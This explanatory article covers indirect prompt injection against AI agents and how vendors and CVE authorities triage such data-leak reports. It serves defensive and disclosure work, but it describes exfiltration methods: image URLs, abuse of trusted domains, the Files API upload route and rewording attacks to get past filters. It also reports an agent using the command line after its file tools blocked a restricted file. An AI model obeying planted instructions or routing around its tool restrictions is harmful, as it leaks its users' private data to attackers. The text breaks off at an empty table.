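# Responding to security reports that AI agents can be manipulated into leaking data they can access

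## How an injected instruction can make an agent leak data

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can read data and take actions for a user. The tools may let it search a mailbox, open files, browse the web, run commands or send messages. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, who can plant instructions in an email, a document or a web page. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An agent that follows the planted instructions may leak its user's data to whoever wrote them.

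In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) distinguishes prompt injection, a term he coined, from jailbreaking, in which someone persuades a model to produce material its maker forbids. He writes that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection because they think a model that recites a dangerous recipe embarrasses only the company that built it. But an injection attack harms the user, who has usually done nothing out of the ordinary.

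### From planted text to lost file

In a hypothetical case, Marta buys parts for a manufacturer, and her AI assistant can open the firm's shared drive. A supplier sends her a quotation that contains, in tiny white type, a paragraph of instructions for any AI that opens the file to find the firm's price limits and send them to a web address. Marta asks the assistant for a summary and gets a good one, but the assistant also opens a confidential file of price limits and sends its contents to the attacker's server.

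The leak required four steps in order: the injected text entered the model's context, the model obeyed it, a tool carried out the model's request, and data left the system. Real reports are much easier to understand when these steps are considered separately.

The context is all the text the model has when it produces its next words: the developer's instructions, Marta's request and now the quotation. The attacker never logged in to anything, because Marta brought the planted paragraph into the context when she asked for a summary. Willison has collected dozens of real cases on his weblog, in which the text got in by different routes. Sasi Levi and Noma Security got their text into Salesforce's Agentforce through the web form that companies use for sales enquiries. Zenity Labs used a customer support email, which the target's systems automatically turned into a ticket that a programmer's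 agent later read. Brave's security team put words too faint for a person to see into an image, and the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser acted on them.

A model that reads a planted instruction may not follow it. Models are non-deterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs, and Marta's assistant might ignore the paragraph on Monday and act on it on Tuesday. Willison reports that the agent in the Zenity case followed the planted text "at least some of the time".

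Even a model that obeys an injected instruction only writes text. To open a file, it has to write a request that the software around it carries out, here with Marta's permissions. The risk therefore depends as much on what the tools allow as on what the model tries to do, and limits on the tools can be easier to get around than they look. The security firm PromptArmor tested Antigravity, Google's programming environment, which by default refuses to open files that a project has marked for exclusion. When the file-reading tools blocked the model from opening a file of passwords and keys, it used the command line, where the restriction did not apply. Sometimes the agent doesn't need to fetch anything. The Claude chat assistant keeps memories of earlier conversations, so it may already have access to private facts when the attack begins.

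Finally, the data has to get out through what is called an exfiltration channel. Images are a common one. Many chat windows load images automatically, and an image's web address can carry extra text. If the agent writes an image address with Marta's price limits added to it, her chat window requests the image from the attacker's server, which records the address and the price limits in it. Links, uploads and emails can also carry data out.

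Developers know about this and often let an agent contact only a list of approved sites. Several leaks of 2025 and 2026 went out through an approved site anyway:

- Superhuman, an email program, allowed images from a Google address that also hosts Google Forms, and a form will store whatever a request contains. The attacker could collect the contents of dozens of emails there.
- Salesforce still trusted a domain whose registration had lapsed. The researchers registered it themselves and watched sales leads arrive.
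- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could reach Anthropic's own servers. PromptArmor had the agent upload the user's files there, into an account belonging to the attacker.

Data can also leak by less obvious routes. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without asking for approval, and those emails could contain external images that leaked data when the user opened the message. Ayush Paul, whose work Willison described in July 2026, attacked the tool Claude uses to fetch web pages. The tool blocked any address Claude had made up but allowed links found on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site of nested links, one per letter, and Claude spelled out its user's name, home city and employer by choosing which links to follow. Anthropic has since closed that route.

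The person who receives a report can use the four stages to work out what the researcher has shown. A screenshot of the assistant repeating a planted phrase proves that the model followed an instruction, but not that the assistant could open a confidential file, let alone send it anywhere. A log entry on an outside server that contains the file's text proves all three.

### The three conditions

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a short test for whether a leak of this kind is possible. An agent is exposed if it combines:

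- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out.

Marta's assistant can read the shared drive and the supplier's quotation, and its chat window loads outside images. This particular theft needs all three. Without the drive, there would be nothing to steal. If the assistant read only documents that Marta's colleagues had written, the supplier could not give it instructions. If the window loaded no outside images and there was no other way to send data out, the price limits would stay on Marta's screen.

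A single tool can supply all three. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector for agents, which uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting tools to a model. The connector could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code repositories, and open pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private material. More often, the user combines all three without noticing, by connecting a mail tool from one company and a browsing tool from another. Each tool may be reasonable alone, and neither company sees the full combination.

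The test identifies what an agent could be made to do but doesn't measure how often an attack would work. Nearly every useful office assistant meets all three conditions, so a report that only points this out has not demonstrated a leak. The test also covers only data theft. An agent that can't send data out could still follow a planted instruction to delete something.

The combination has caused trouble in many products. In June 2025 Willison listed fourteen cases from the previous two years or so, in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack, Amazon Q and xAI's Grok, and three more from the preceding few weeks. He writes that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent out. A fix of that kind may leave the model just as likely to follow the next planted instruction.

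### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, one of the best-known flaws in web software. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a website takes the surname a visitor types and pastes it into a command to look up that customer. An attacker can type something that ends the surname early and then adds another command. The database receives all of this as one string of text and runs both commands.

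Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database interprets the command before filling the blank, so it treats whatever the visitor typed as a value, even if they entered a valid SQL command as their surname.

SQL injection resembles the attack in Marta's quotation, since in both cases a stranger supplies data and a machine treats it as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that the resemblance is dangerous because it leads people to expect the same remedy. A database engine handles commands and values differently, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. A language model makes no such distinction. It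 takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The developer's instructions, Marta's request and the supplier's paragraph all arrive in that one sequence, with no separate place for the supplier's text.

Developers use tags to mark whether text comes from the developer, the user, or a tool that has returned a web page, and models learn in training to recognise these tags. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, asked why injections work in spite of them. A model might recognise the planted text as tool output and follow it anyway, or it might mistake the text for something a more authoritative speaker had said. Both would produce the same output, so the researchers designed an attack that should succeed only if the model had mistaken the speaker. They report that this confusion predicted success both for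 that attack and for standard injections against agents. If they are right, a tag is only one clue to who is speaking, and an attacker's wording can outweigh it.

David C proposes a different comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. Marta's assistant fits this description well, since the supplier isn't allowed to open the negotiation file and gets the assistant, which has access, to open it. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C regards a language model as "inherently confusable" and concludes that its owners can only make attacks less likely and less damaging. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, it may be a poor use for a language model.

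This argument is based on how current models work, and he hedges it, writing that injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. Some researchers are trying to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model itself. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026), a paper on injection through the templates that format a conversation, cites one such design, ASIDE, which aims to separate the two in the model's architecture. A developer responding to a report now has to assume that the model lacks this separation.

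The history of SQL injection is not very reassuring either. Researchers first described it in the 1990s, and David C says attacks peaked around 2010, after websites everywhere had come to depend on databases. Safe defaults became normal only after a decade of break-ins, even though SQL injection had a good remedy.

### What normally happens to a vulnerability report

Software companies usually handle a security report about an agent through the same established process as reports of other flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner bodies in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain described this process in July 2026 in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. An outside researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately, following the supplier's published policy. The supplier acknowledges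 the report, ideally within two or three business days, and then triages it, making a first assessment of whether it is valid, in scope, new and urgent. Engineers write a fix and, as good practice, let the researcher check it. At a time agreed with the researcher, the supplier publishes an advisory listing the affected versions, root cause, severity and remedy. This process is called coordinated disclosure.

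Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, CISA may publish a vulnerability as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, whether or not a patch is available. This applies when CISA is acting as go-between and the vendor does not respond or will not set a reasonable timetable.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a CVE ID, so that people know they are discussing the same flaw. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation authorised to assign these IDs. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), it is often the supplier of the affected product.

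The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 based on its properties. In *Vulnerability Metrics*, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels version 3 scores from 7.0 to 8.9 high and scores of 9.0 or above critical, and cautions that CVSS does not measure risk. A bug bounty programme pays outside researchers for valid reports within a published scope.

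All of this developed around flaws that have a specific location in the code and affect specific versions. Suppose Marta's firm also runs an ordinary supplier portal with an SQL injection flaw in releases 4.1 to 4.6. Every time the researcher sends a particular request, the portal returns another customer's record. Release 4.7 uses a parameterised query, so the same request returns nothing, and an engineer can point to the changed line. The leak through Marta's assistant is much harder to reproduce and trace. The planted paragraph may work on two attempts out of five. The developer may have updated the model last week without any change visible to Marta, and her firm's settings may differ from the researcher's.

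Some agent flaws can be recorded like conventional bugs. The Common Weakness Enumeration, the catalogue of weakness types that CVE records draw on, has an entry for prompt injection called *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. One CVE record under that entry, for the open-source program DeepSeek-Reasonix, lists versions up to 2.52.0 as affected and 2.53.0 as unaffected. But according to the entry's guidance, the root cause of an indirect injection may be a different weakness. People also disagree about whether a leak like Marta's is a "vulnerability" at all. The table compares typical cases, but some conventional bugs are also intermittent, and some agent leaks involve an ordinary coding error at one of the four stages.

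| | Conventional software bug | Leak through an injected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | An error in code or configuration | A model that follows planted text, in a product that gives it private data and a way out |
| Repeatability | The same input usually gives the same result | The same document may work on one attempt and fail on the next |
| Affected version | A range of release numbers | A combination of model, developer's instructions, connected tools and settings, which may change without a new release number |
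| Meaning of "fixed" | The code no longer allows the action | Ordinary code now blocks the access or the exit, or the model obeys less often |
| Proof of the fix | The original test fails, and the changed code explains why | Repeated attempts with reworded attacks fail, and a direct test confirms any block in code |

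## Deciding whether a report describes a vulnerability

Suppose a researcher finds the leak through Marta's assistant and reports it to the company that makes the assistant. Before anyone works on a fix, the company has to decide whether the report describes a vulnerability. If the company says yes, security engineers will investigate, and the leak may get a CVE ID. If it says no, the report may go to the people who train the model, or nobody may look at it again. In October 2025 Anthropic rejected a report of this kind, then acknowledged five days later that it should have accepted the report.

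### What counts under the CVE rules

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Its definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". For example, nobody at Marta's firm wrote a policy against suppliers reading price limits through an AI assistant, but the permissions on the shared drive imply one. The definition doesn't require a mistake in any particular line of code.

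The programme wrote its detailed rules for CNAs, which have to decide whether a flaw qualifies for an ID. Other developers can use the same rules as a guide, and any developer can fix a problem that wouldn't qualify. Version 4.2.0 took effect on 25 August 2026. Five of its rules matter most for agent leaks:

- Under rule 4.1.2, behaviour that has no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. An increase in an attacker's access is one example of an impact.
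- Under rule 4.1.3, insecure default settings should count.
- Under rule 4.1.6, getting past an inherently imperfect detection or mitigation technique should not normally count.
- Under rule 4.2.3, a CNA must not base its decision solely on the type of technology, such as AI.
- Under rule 4.4.3, a CNA that has made a good-faith effort and still can't decide should assign an ID.

Only rule 4.2.3 is an obligation. The others are recommendations, and the programme expects CNAs to use judgement in applying them.

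Under Rule 4.2.3, a CNA can't reject a report or assign an ID just because a language model was involved. It can still reject a report for a reason that comes up often with AI, such as the lack of any security impact.

Under the rule on defaults, a CNA should treat a default as a vulnerability if it produces surprising or poorly documented security behaviour, or if it lets an attacker exploit the product directly. The CNA may decide not to if the default is consistently well documented and widely known. If an authorised user has changed a setting and the effects are well documented or commonly understood, the CNA should not treat the result as a vulnerability. The programme warns that these decisions are complicated and that people are more likely to dispute them.

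The programme favours assigning an ID in doubtful cases because the ID lets people identify and discuss a "Vulnerability-like" issue, even if they later conclude that it was something else. A researcher can dispute a CNA's decision.

### When a filter fails and a file leaks

Suppose Marta's assistant has a filter that scans every incoming document and blocks any that seems to contain instructions for an AI. The filter blocks the supplier's first quotation. The researcher rewords the hidden paragraph, the filter lets the new version through, and the assistant sends the file of price limits to the researcher's server.

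An engineer who sees this as a report about a filter will apply rule 4.1.6 and conclude that it doesn't describe a vulnerability, because no filter can recognise every wording of an instruction. But an engineer who focuses on the stolen file will conclude that it does under rule 4.1.2, because an outsider gained access to confidential data. Rule 4.1.2 only excludes reports without a security impact, so an impact alone doesn't make something a vulnerability. This leak also fits the definition of a vulnerability, though, since the supplier obtained a file that the drive's permissions should have kept from them.

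One of the two engineers is judging the filter, which an attacker can evade. The other is judging an assistant that will open a confidential file and send it to any address while working on a stranger's document. Rule 4.1.6 excuses the evasion but not the assistant's behaviour, which was possible before anyone added a filter. A developer can test this by imagining the product without the filter. If the leak would still cross a boundary that the product implies, the filter was a partial defence against an existing vulnerability.

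The same reasoning applies to a model trained to ignore planted instructions. Rule 4.1.6 doesn't mention models, but this training is also a defence that sometimes fails. A report that the model followed a planted instruction, with nothing further, would be hard to distinguish from a report that a filter missed one.

However, this argument could apply too broadly. If an agent counts as vulnerable whenever an attacker could in principle get past its filter and its training, then every agent that meets Willison's three conditions is vulnerable. Users would learn very little from an ID for each one. The researcher's report about Marta's assistant is more useful because it identifies a particular way for data to leak, through a chat window that loads images from any address, and the assistant's developer can fix that.

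Some products have no such route that the developer can close. An assistant that answers customers' letters, for example, must be able to email strangers to do its job. The developer might then have to rely on training and filtering alone. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a leak is then a vulnerability or a known limit of the design, though Rule 4.4.3 would favour assigning an ID.

### Is the injection itself the weakness?

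People who agree that a leak is a vulnerability may still disagree about what is wrong with the product. The diagnosis affects which reports a developer treats as duplicates and what its engineers try to change.

One view is that the injection itself is the weakness. The Common Weakness Enumeration entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish users' input from the developer's directives. The entry attributes this to developers' decisions, such as designing an application to send trusted and untrusted text to the model without differentiating them. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a public database's copy of the entry, lists an attacker reading the application's data among the possible consequences.

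There is a good argument for this view. In Marta's case, the features that open files and display images work as designed. The attack begins when the model treats the supplier's text as an instruction, and without that step there would be no leak. Classifying such cases together also lets people see how often they occur.

A leak caused by prompt injection can cross a clear boundary and have affected and fixed versions like any other bug. For example, GitLab, a service where programmers store code and discuss their work, lets them make an issue (a written record of a bug or task) private. CVE-2024-3303 describes a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to obtain the contents of a private issue. According to *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a listing by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, the flaw affected releases from version 16.0 until it was fixed in versions 17.6.5,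 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. The record, published in February 2025, classifies the flaw under CWE-1427.

But the classification reveals little about how GitLab fixed the problem. Both references in CIRCL's record require permission to open, so outsiders can't tell whether GitLab changed how it built the prompt, what the model could read or the route by which data could leave. The words "Improper Neutralization" in the entry's title also suggest that a developer could neutralise the input properly. David C's objection to the comparison with SQL injection applies here, because current models have no equivalent of a parameterised query.

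The guidance for CWE-1427 allows for a different root cause when someone inadvertently put sensitive information in a prompt, the product trusted a third-party source it should not have, or the attack is really a jailbreak. The CVE record for DeepSeek-Reasonix lists both CWE-1427 and a weakness for accepting untrusted data along with trusted data.

The security researcher Joseph Thacker, in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, argues that injection is usually only the means of delivery. He used to treat it as a vulnerability in its own right and changed his mind. He asks readers to imagine an application that lets people chat with their email. An attacker sends a message with planted instructions, and the application leaks a summary of the user's mail by one of three routes:

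- It displays an image from the attacker's server, with the summary in the image's address.
- It emails the summary to the attacker.
- It opens a page on the attacker's site and includes the summary in the request.

The repairs differ even though the injection is almost the same each time. The developer could stop loading images from unknown sites, ask the user to approve outgoing email, or let the model open only addresses the user has supplied. Thacker concludes that the bug is whatever the product allows the model to do once an attacker has influenced it. He estimates that this holds around 95% of the time, but gives no count of cases to support the figure.

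He also complains that some companies see "prompt injection" in two reports and close one as a duplicate, so the researcher loses a payment and a separate flaw can stay open. He advises researchers to name the actual bug in the title, for example "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent".

The CVE Program rules support Thacker on duplicates. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should assign different IDs to vulnerabilities that a developer can fix independently, and a single ID if they are uncertain whether the fixes are independent. By this test, Thacker's three leaks would be three vulnerabilities. But when several conditions have to occur together to cause a vulnerability, a CNA should treat them as one, so the injection and the image loading in a single leak would not get separate IDs.

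Thacker is less precise when he writes that the real bug is the impact of the injection. In a talk summarised in the CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025), Connor Mullaly of MITRE, which runs the programme's secretariat, separated impact from root cause. He said that dozens of different weaknesses can have the same impact, whereas a root cause explains why something happened. In Marta's case, the impact is the theft of the price limits, and the root cause, on Thacker's view, would be that the chat window loads images from any address.

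Thacker also accepts an exception. Suppose an AI system reviews security logs and raises alerts about signs of an attack, and an intruder writes text into the logs that causes it to ignore a real threat. There is no outbound route to close, and having a person check every log would defeat the purpose of the system. He would call the injection itself a vulnerability in this case. The assistant that has to email strangers comes close to this exception, and there may be more such products than his 5% allows for.

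NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* reaches a similar conclusion by considering the purpose of CVE IDs. It proposes two tests for assigning an ID to a model: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for an ID to help users find and fix it. NVIDIA argues that the answer to both is almost always no. The company says a model that responds to adversarial text is working as designed, like a database that runs an attacker's query passed to it by a careless website. Its main exception is a model deliberately corrupted through its training data.

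NVIDIA publishes its own models, so it has an interest in keeping CVE IDs off them. But its argument doesn't exempt developers of agents, because NVIDIA wants the IDs assigned to applications, and an agent is an application built around a model.

A developer can record a leak as both a prompt injection and a missing restriction, such as one on image loading. If the record mentions only prompt injection, engineers may spend months on training while data can still leak through image loading. Engineers who read only about image loading may block it without noticing that the model will follow the next planted instruction to leak data another way. The missing restriction is usually better for titling the report and identifying duplicates, with the injection recorded as the method of attack.

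### Model safety and accepted risk

A developer may agree that something went wrong but argue that it isn't a security matter, because the model followed a bad instruction and only the people who train it can make it follow fewer. A security engineer can't patch a model's judgement the way they would patch a supplier portal, so sending the report to the training team could be the quickest way to put it to use.

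In *No CVE, no problem?*, a post for the security company Zafran, Keller writes that injection cases typically don't get CVE IDs because they concern how a system behaves rather than a discrete defect that someone can patch. His example is seven issues in ChatGPT that might have leaked personal data. The GitLab record shows that some injection cases do get CVE IDs.

The model safety argument applies only to the second stage of the attack, where the model obeys the attacker's instructions. Ordinary code controls the tools and how data can leave the system.

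Johann Rehberger, the researcher whose report Anthropic rejected, separates safety from security differently: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." This distinction fits Marta's case, since the supplier planted the paragraph on purpose. It is too simple as a general rule, because model safety teams also deal with people who deliberately try to obtain forbidden material. A more reliable test is whether an outsider has crossed a boundary that protects someone else.

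Another reply is that the developer documented the risk and the user accepted it. A useful agent can't be free of risk, and an informed adult may decide that the convenience is worth the risk. The CVE rules allow for this in how they treat well-documented defaults and settings that users change themselves.

That reply works only if the warning describes what the product does. Marta couldn't tell from a general statement about AI making mistakes that opening a quotation could send a file to the supplier. She also needs a practical way to act on the warning. Watching the assistant wouldn't help much if the leak happens in a hidden image request. Her colleagues may also be at risk, since the shared drive contains their files and they never saw the warning.

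### The CVE working group's playbook

The CVE Program has been trying to produce clearer guidance on AI since 2024. At the CVE Board's August 2024 meeting, the AI Working Group's questions included whether poor output from an AI product could be a vulnerability, and how to record affected versions of a service that changes every day. By the Board's December meeting, the group had prepared a survey on the subject. One member at that meeting called the matter urgent and warned that outside organisations might otherwise define what counts as a vulnerability.

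By the CVE Board's January 2025 meeting, the group was drafting a document to guide what the programme told CNAs. According to the CVE Program's April 2025 notes, a review of the first draft of an "AI Playbook" was planned for 12 May.

The fullest official description of the playbook is in the CVE Board's minutes of October 2025, when it was still a draft. It was meant to clarify when vulnerabilities in AI systems should get CVE IDs, and it covered prompt injection and flaws in how software loads saved models. The working group stressed that most problems arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to the position of Thacker and NVIDIA. Board members also discussed the need for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

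The group does not appear to have published the playbook since then. In July 2026 the CVE Program held a forum on a different subject, using AI to discover vulnerabilities. According to the programme's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026), the forum's discussion of data standards and CVE processes produced no clear consensus on broader changes to the programme.

Keller writes that the group suggested early on that injections that merely evade detection generally would not qualify for a CVE ID, but those that produce a familiar security weakness, such as the exposure of personal data, could. This account is second-hand, and the group may have changed its mind, so a developer should not treat it as a rule. It agrees, however, with the most natural way of reading rules 4.1.2 and 4.1.6 together.

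### The report on Claude's Files API

Claude can write and run programs in a sandbox, a separate computing environment meant to contain their effects. In 2025 Anthropic gave the sandbox access to the network. By default, it could connect only to package managers, the services programmers use to download software components. Anthropic's documentation described this as a balance between functionality and security.

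Rehberger noticed that the first entry on the short list of permitted sites was Anthropic's own API, which other programs use to access the company's services. One of those services, the Files API, stores files for whoever holds the account. *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes what he was able to do with the Files API.

Rehberger planted instructions in a document. When the user asked Claude to analyse the document, Claude retrieved the user's most recent conversation, saved it in the sandbox and uploaded it to Anthropic with an access key that Rehberger had supplied. The file therefore arrived in Rehberger's account instead of the user's, and he could open it there. By his reading of the documentation, an attacker could take up to 30 megabytes at a time and repeat the process with more files. The network setting restricted which sites Claude could contact, but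 not whose account received the data.

Rehberger reported this on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, a platform that handles reports for companies. An hour later he received a reply closing the ticket and describing the issue as "explicitly out of scope". A further explanation called it a matter of model safety. Rehberger published his findings, and on 30 October he added an update saying Anthropic had confirmed that such data exfiltration vulnerabilities were in scope, that the ticket should not have been closed, and that it would address a "process hiccup". SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* confirms that Anthropic contacted him after he published.

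The people who closed the ticket had some grounds to do so. The attack depended on Claude following planted text, and after the first success Claude refused to follow it for some time, until Rehberger reworked the instructions. Anthropic's documentation had also warned that an attacker could trick Claude into sending information to malicious third parties, and it advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. Someone handling a long queue of jailbreak reports could have read this one as a model misbehaving in a way Anthropic had already documented.

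Neither ground is strong enough. Claude's refusals are like a filter that catches some attacks, so getting past them would not by itself be a vulnerability. But the researcher also showed that a stranger could obtain a private conversation. He proposed letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account, which doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. The fact that ordinary code could fix the problem is good evidence that it was not confined to the model.

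The documented warning doesn't settle the matter either. Version 4.2.0 of the CVE rules offers a useful test, although it came into force ten months later and concerns CVE IDs, not bounty tickets. Under it, a CNA may excuse a default that is consistently well documented and widely known. Anthropic had published the list of permitted sites and the general warning. But a user who saw a setting restricted to package managers would not expect it to let a stranger receive a private conversation, and Rehberger made the same point. The feature was also new, so its risks can hardly have been widely known. This default fits the rules' description of surprising security behaviour much better than it fits that exception.

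Even a correct reading of the programme's scope would not have settled whether the report described a vulnerability. A company can exclude some real vulnerabilities from its bounty programme, so "out of scope" doesn't mean a product is safe. The first reply combined the decision about scope with the judgement about the flaw, and didn't give Rehberger a separate assessment of either.

Anthropic was right to reverse the decision. An outsider had obtained someone else's data under the default setting, after the user had only asked for help with a document. A clear warning about this exact route would have made the case harder to decide. It would have been harder still if the user had read such a warning and then opened the network to every site, because the CVE rules generally don't count the effects of well-documented changes users make themselves as vulnerabilities.

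In its reversal, Anthropic confirmed that researchers should report such leaks, but it did not commit to a particular fix, a severity rating or a CVE ID. SecurityWeek asked the company whether it planned a mitigation but had no answer by the time it published. PromptArmor later used the same route to take files from Claude Cowork.

### Five questions for a new report

The CVE rules and the Files API case suggest five questions. A developer can ask them in order, because the early answers often settle whether a report describes a vulnerability.

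1. Who is the attacker? A leak caused by an outsider, or by one customer against another, is a stronger candidate than something users do to their own sessions.
2. Whose data is it, and who receives it? If nobody obtains anything they were not already entitled to see, there may be no loss of confidentiality.
3. Which security boundary did the attack cross? The developer should look for a limit that its permissions, settings or documentation promised or implied. A filter that tries to spot attacks is a defence of the boundary and usually not a boundary itself.
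4. Did the attack work with the default settings? If not, the developer should find out who changed them and what the product told that person.
5. What did the victim have to do? Asking for a summary is ordinary use. Approving an upload after a specific and accurate warning is quite different.

The table applies these questions to four typical reports.

| | User jailbreaks their own session | User reveals the system prompt | Attacker's text passes an injection filter, but no data leaks | Agent sends a user's file to a stranger |
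|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | The user | An outsider | An outsider |
| Data | Nobody's private data | The developer's instructions | None | The user's file |
| Boundary | A limit on content, not on access | Usually none, unless the developer promised secrecy | None crossed yet | The stranger had no permission to read the file |
| Defaults | Rarely matter | Rarely matter | Matter if the filter is off or misconfigured | Strengthen the case if unchanged |
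| Victim's action | No victim | None | None | Ordinary use, such as asking for a summary |
| Usual decision | Not a security vulnerability | Not a vulnerability by itself | Not a vulnerability by itself | Vulnerability |

CNAs have not always followed the decisions in the last row. In 2026, each of the three cases that would normally be rejected under the table had a close counterpart with a CVE ID.

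A user who persuades a chatbot to write forbidden material has broken the developer's rules, but has gained no access to anyone's data. The developer should pass the report to the people responsible for model safety. However, PointGuard AI's *Millie Chatbot Prompt Injection Vulnerability (CVE-2026-4399)* describes a CVE ID assigned to a chatbot whose restrictions an attacker could get around with carefully framed requests. The security company warns that this could lead to "unintended data disclosure or policy violations". A jailbreak that only produces text the developer would rather not see doesn't change the answers to the second and third questions. If it lets one customer read another's records, those answers do change, and the developer should handle it as a vulnerability.

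A system prompt is the set of hidden instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. One CVE record under CWE-1427 is for OpsTree's monitoring product REMS, whose chat assistant revealed its system prompt to any logged-in user who asked in the right way. VulnCheck, a security company that acts as a CNA, assigned the ID. According to the record, the revealed instructions could help an attacker devise further injections.

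That is a weak reason on its own, because almost any detail about a product could help someone attack it. A developer who had promised to keep the instructions secret, or had put a password in them, would bear more responsibility. However, the guidance for CWE-1427 suggests that putting sensitive information in a prompt may be a different weakness. The developer would need to move the password out of the instructions, because training the assistant not to reveal it would not be enough.

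VulnCheck also assigned an ID to a filter failure. Its *PraisonAI before 4.6.78 Prompt Injection Defense Bypass* (2026) explains that the injection defence in PraisonAI, a program for building agents, blocked only messages it rated critical. A message was rated critical only if at least three families of detectors matched it, so one that matched one or two could be rated high and still reach the model. VulnCheck scored the flaw as causing no loss of confidentiality.

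Rule 4.1.6 would exclude the ordinary case, in which an attacker finds wording that the detectors miss. But the rule makes exceptions for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and for specific vulnerabilities in an implementation. PraisonAI's detectors had flagged the message as dangerous, and the program let it through anyway. That looks like a logic error that the developers could correct in a new release. VulnCheck assigned the ID in July 2026, before the current rules (version 4.2.0) took effect, but the decision would be defensible under them.

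The case of the file sent to a stranger is the easiest of the four to decide, because an outsider obtained a user's private data through the default settings while the user was using the product as intended. Before accepting the report, the developer should check whether the researcher changed a setting without mentioning it or used a test account with unusual permissions. But it should not reject the report just because the attack failed on some attempts. If Marta's assistant sends out the price limits once in every five tries, the supplier still gets the file. The failure rate affects how urgently the developer must act, but the product has a vulnerability either way.

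## Publishing which reports are accepted and paid for

A developer can settle many questions about which reports it will accept and pay for by publishing a reporting policy before the first report arrives. Researchers read the policy to decide whether a leak is worth a week of their time, and the people who sort incoming reports use it to decide what to pass on. One badly worded line can keep a good report from reaching a security engineer.

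### What to decide in advance

Much of a policy for an agent can be the same as for any other software. The developer needs to state:

- which products the policy covers, and whether that includes connectors, test versions and agents that customers build for themselves;
- which harms qualify, such as a user's data reaching a stranger;
- what the policy excludes, in words that don't also exclude a leak;
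- what evidence a researcher must send, given that the same attack may work once and then fail;
- how soon someone will acknowledge the report and decide on it;
- which accounts and data a researcher may test with, since planting instructions in a document is exactly what a criminal would do;
- how much it pays, and for what;
- when the researcher may publish, including after a rejection.

Requiring evidence matters more now that AI makes plausible reports easy to write. Google's *Expanding Transparency*, a post on changes to its bounty programme, says that duplicate reports are at fifteen times their 2023 level and that the average report is three times as long. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, says that Google has stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme because invalid AI-generated submissions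 overwhelmed the reviewers. A developer that asks for too little proof may receive too many reports to read any of them properly.

### How AI companies' policies treat injection

Many companies have not published a policy. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) looked for public rules on reporting flaws at 264 AI companies from the product lists of the research firm Gartner. They found no reporting channel at 36%. Another 40% ran bug bounties, and about 16% accepted reports under published rules without paying. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

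The researchers counted how many of these policies included or excluded each type of AI flaw. Nine included unauthorised access to data and none excluded it. Ten included prompt injection and four excluded it, while three included jailbreaks and eight excluded them. Companies seem to agree more when they name a harm than when they name a technique, although four policies included "data leakage" and two excluded it.

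These counts are small, and they cover companies' published policies, not how they handled real reports. For example, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection, even though its policy didn't mention AI. The study also ends in August 2025, before Google and OpenAI introduced their current programmes.

Eight companies said they excluded AI flaws because they wanted a demonstrable impact, seven because the behaviour was expected from a model, and five because the flaw was not reproducible. The last reason is a serious obstacle for anyone reporting a leak that happens only some of the time.

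### The rules at four companies

The table compares one programme from each of four large developers. OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, alongside an existing bounty for conventional security flaws. Anthropic last revised the bounty rules shown here in May 2026, and Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* lists its latest revision in April 2026. The products, harms and base rewards for Google's AI programme come from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The entries on evidence, response and publication come from Google's older general bounty rules, so the AI programme may differ.

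| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
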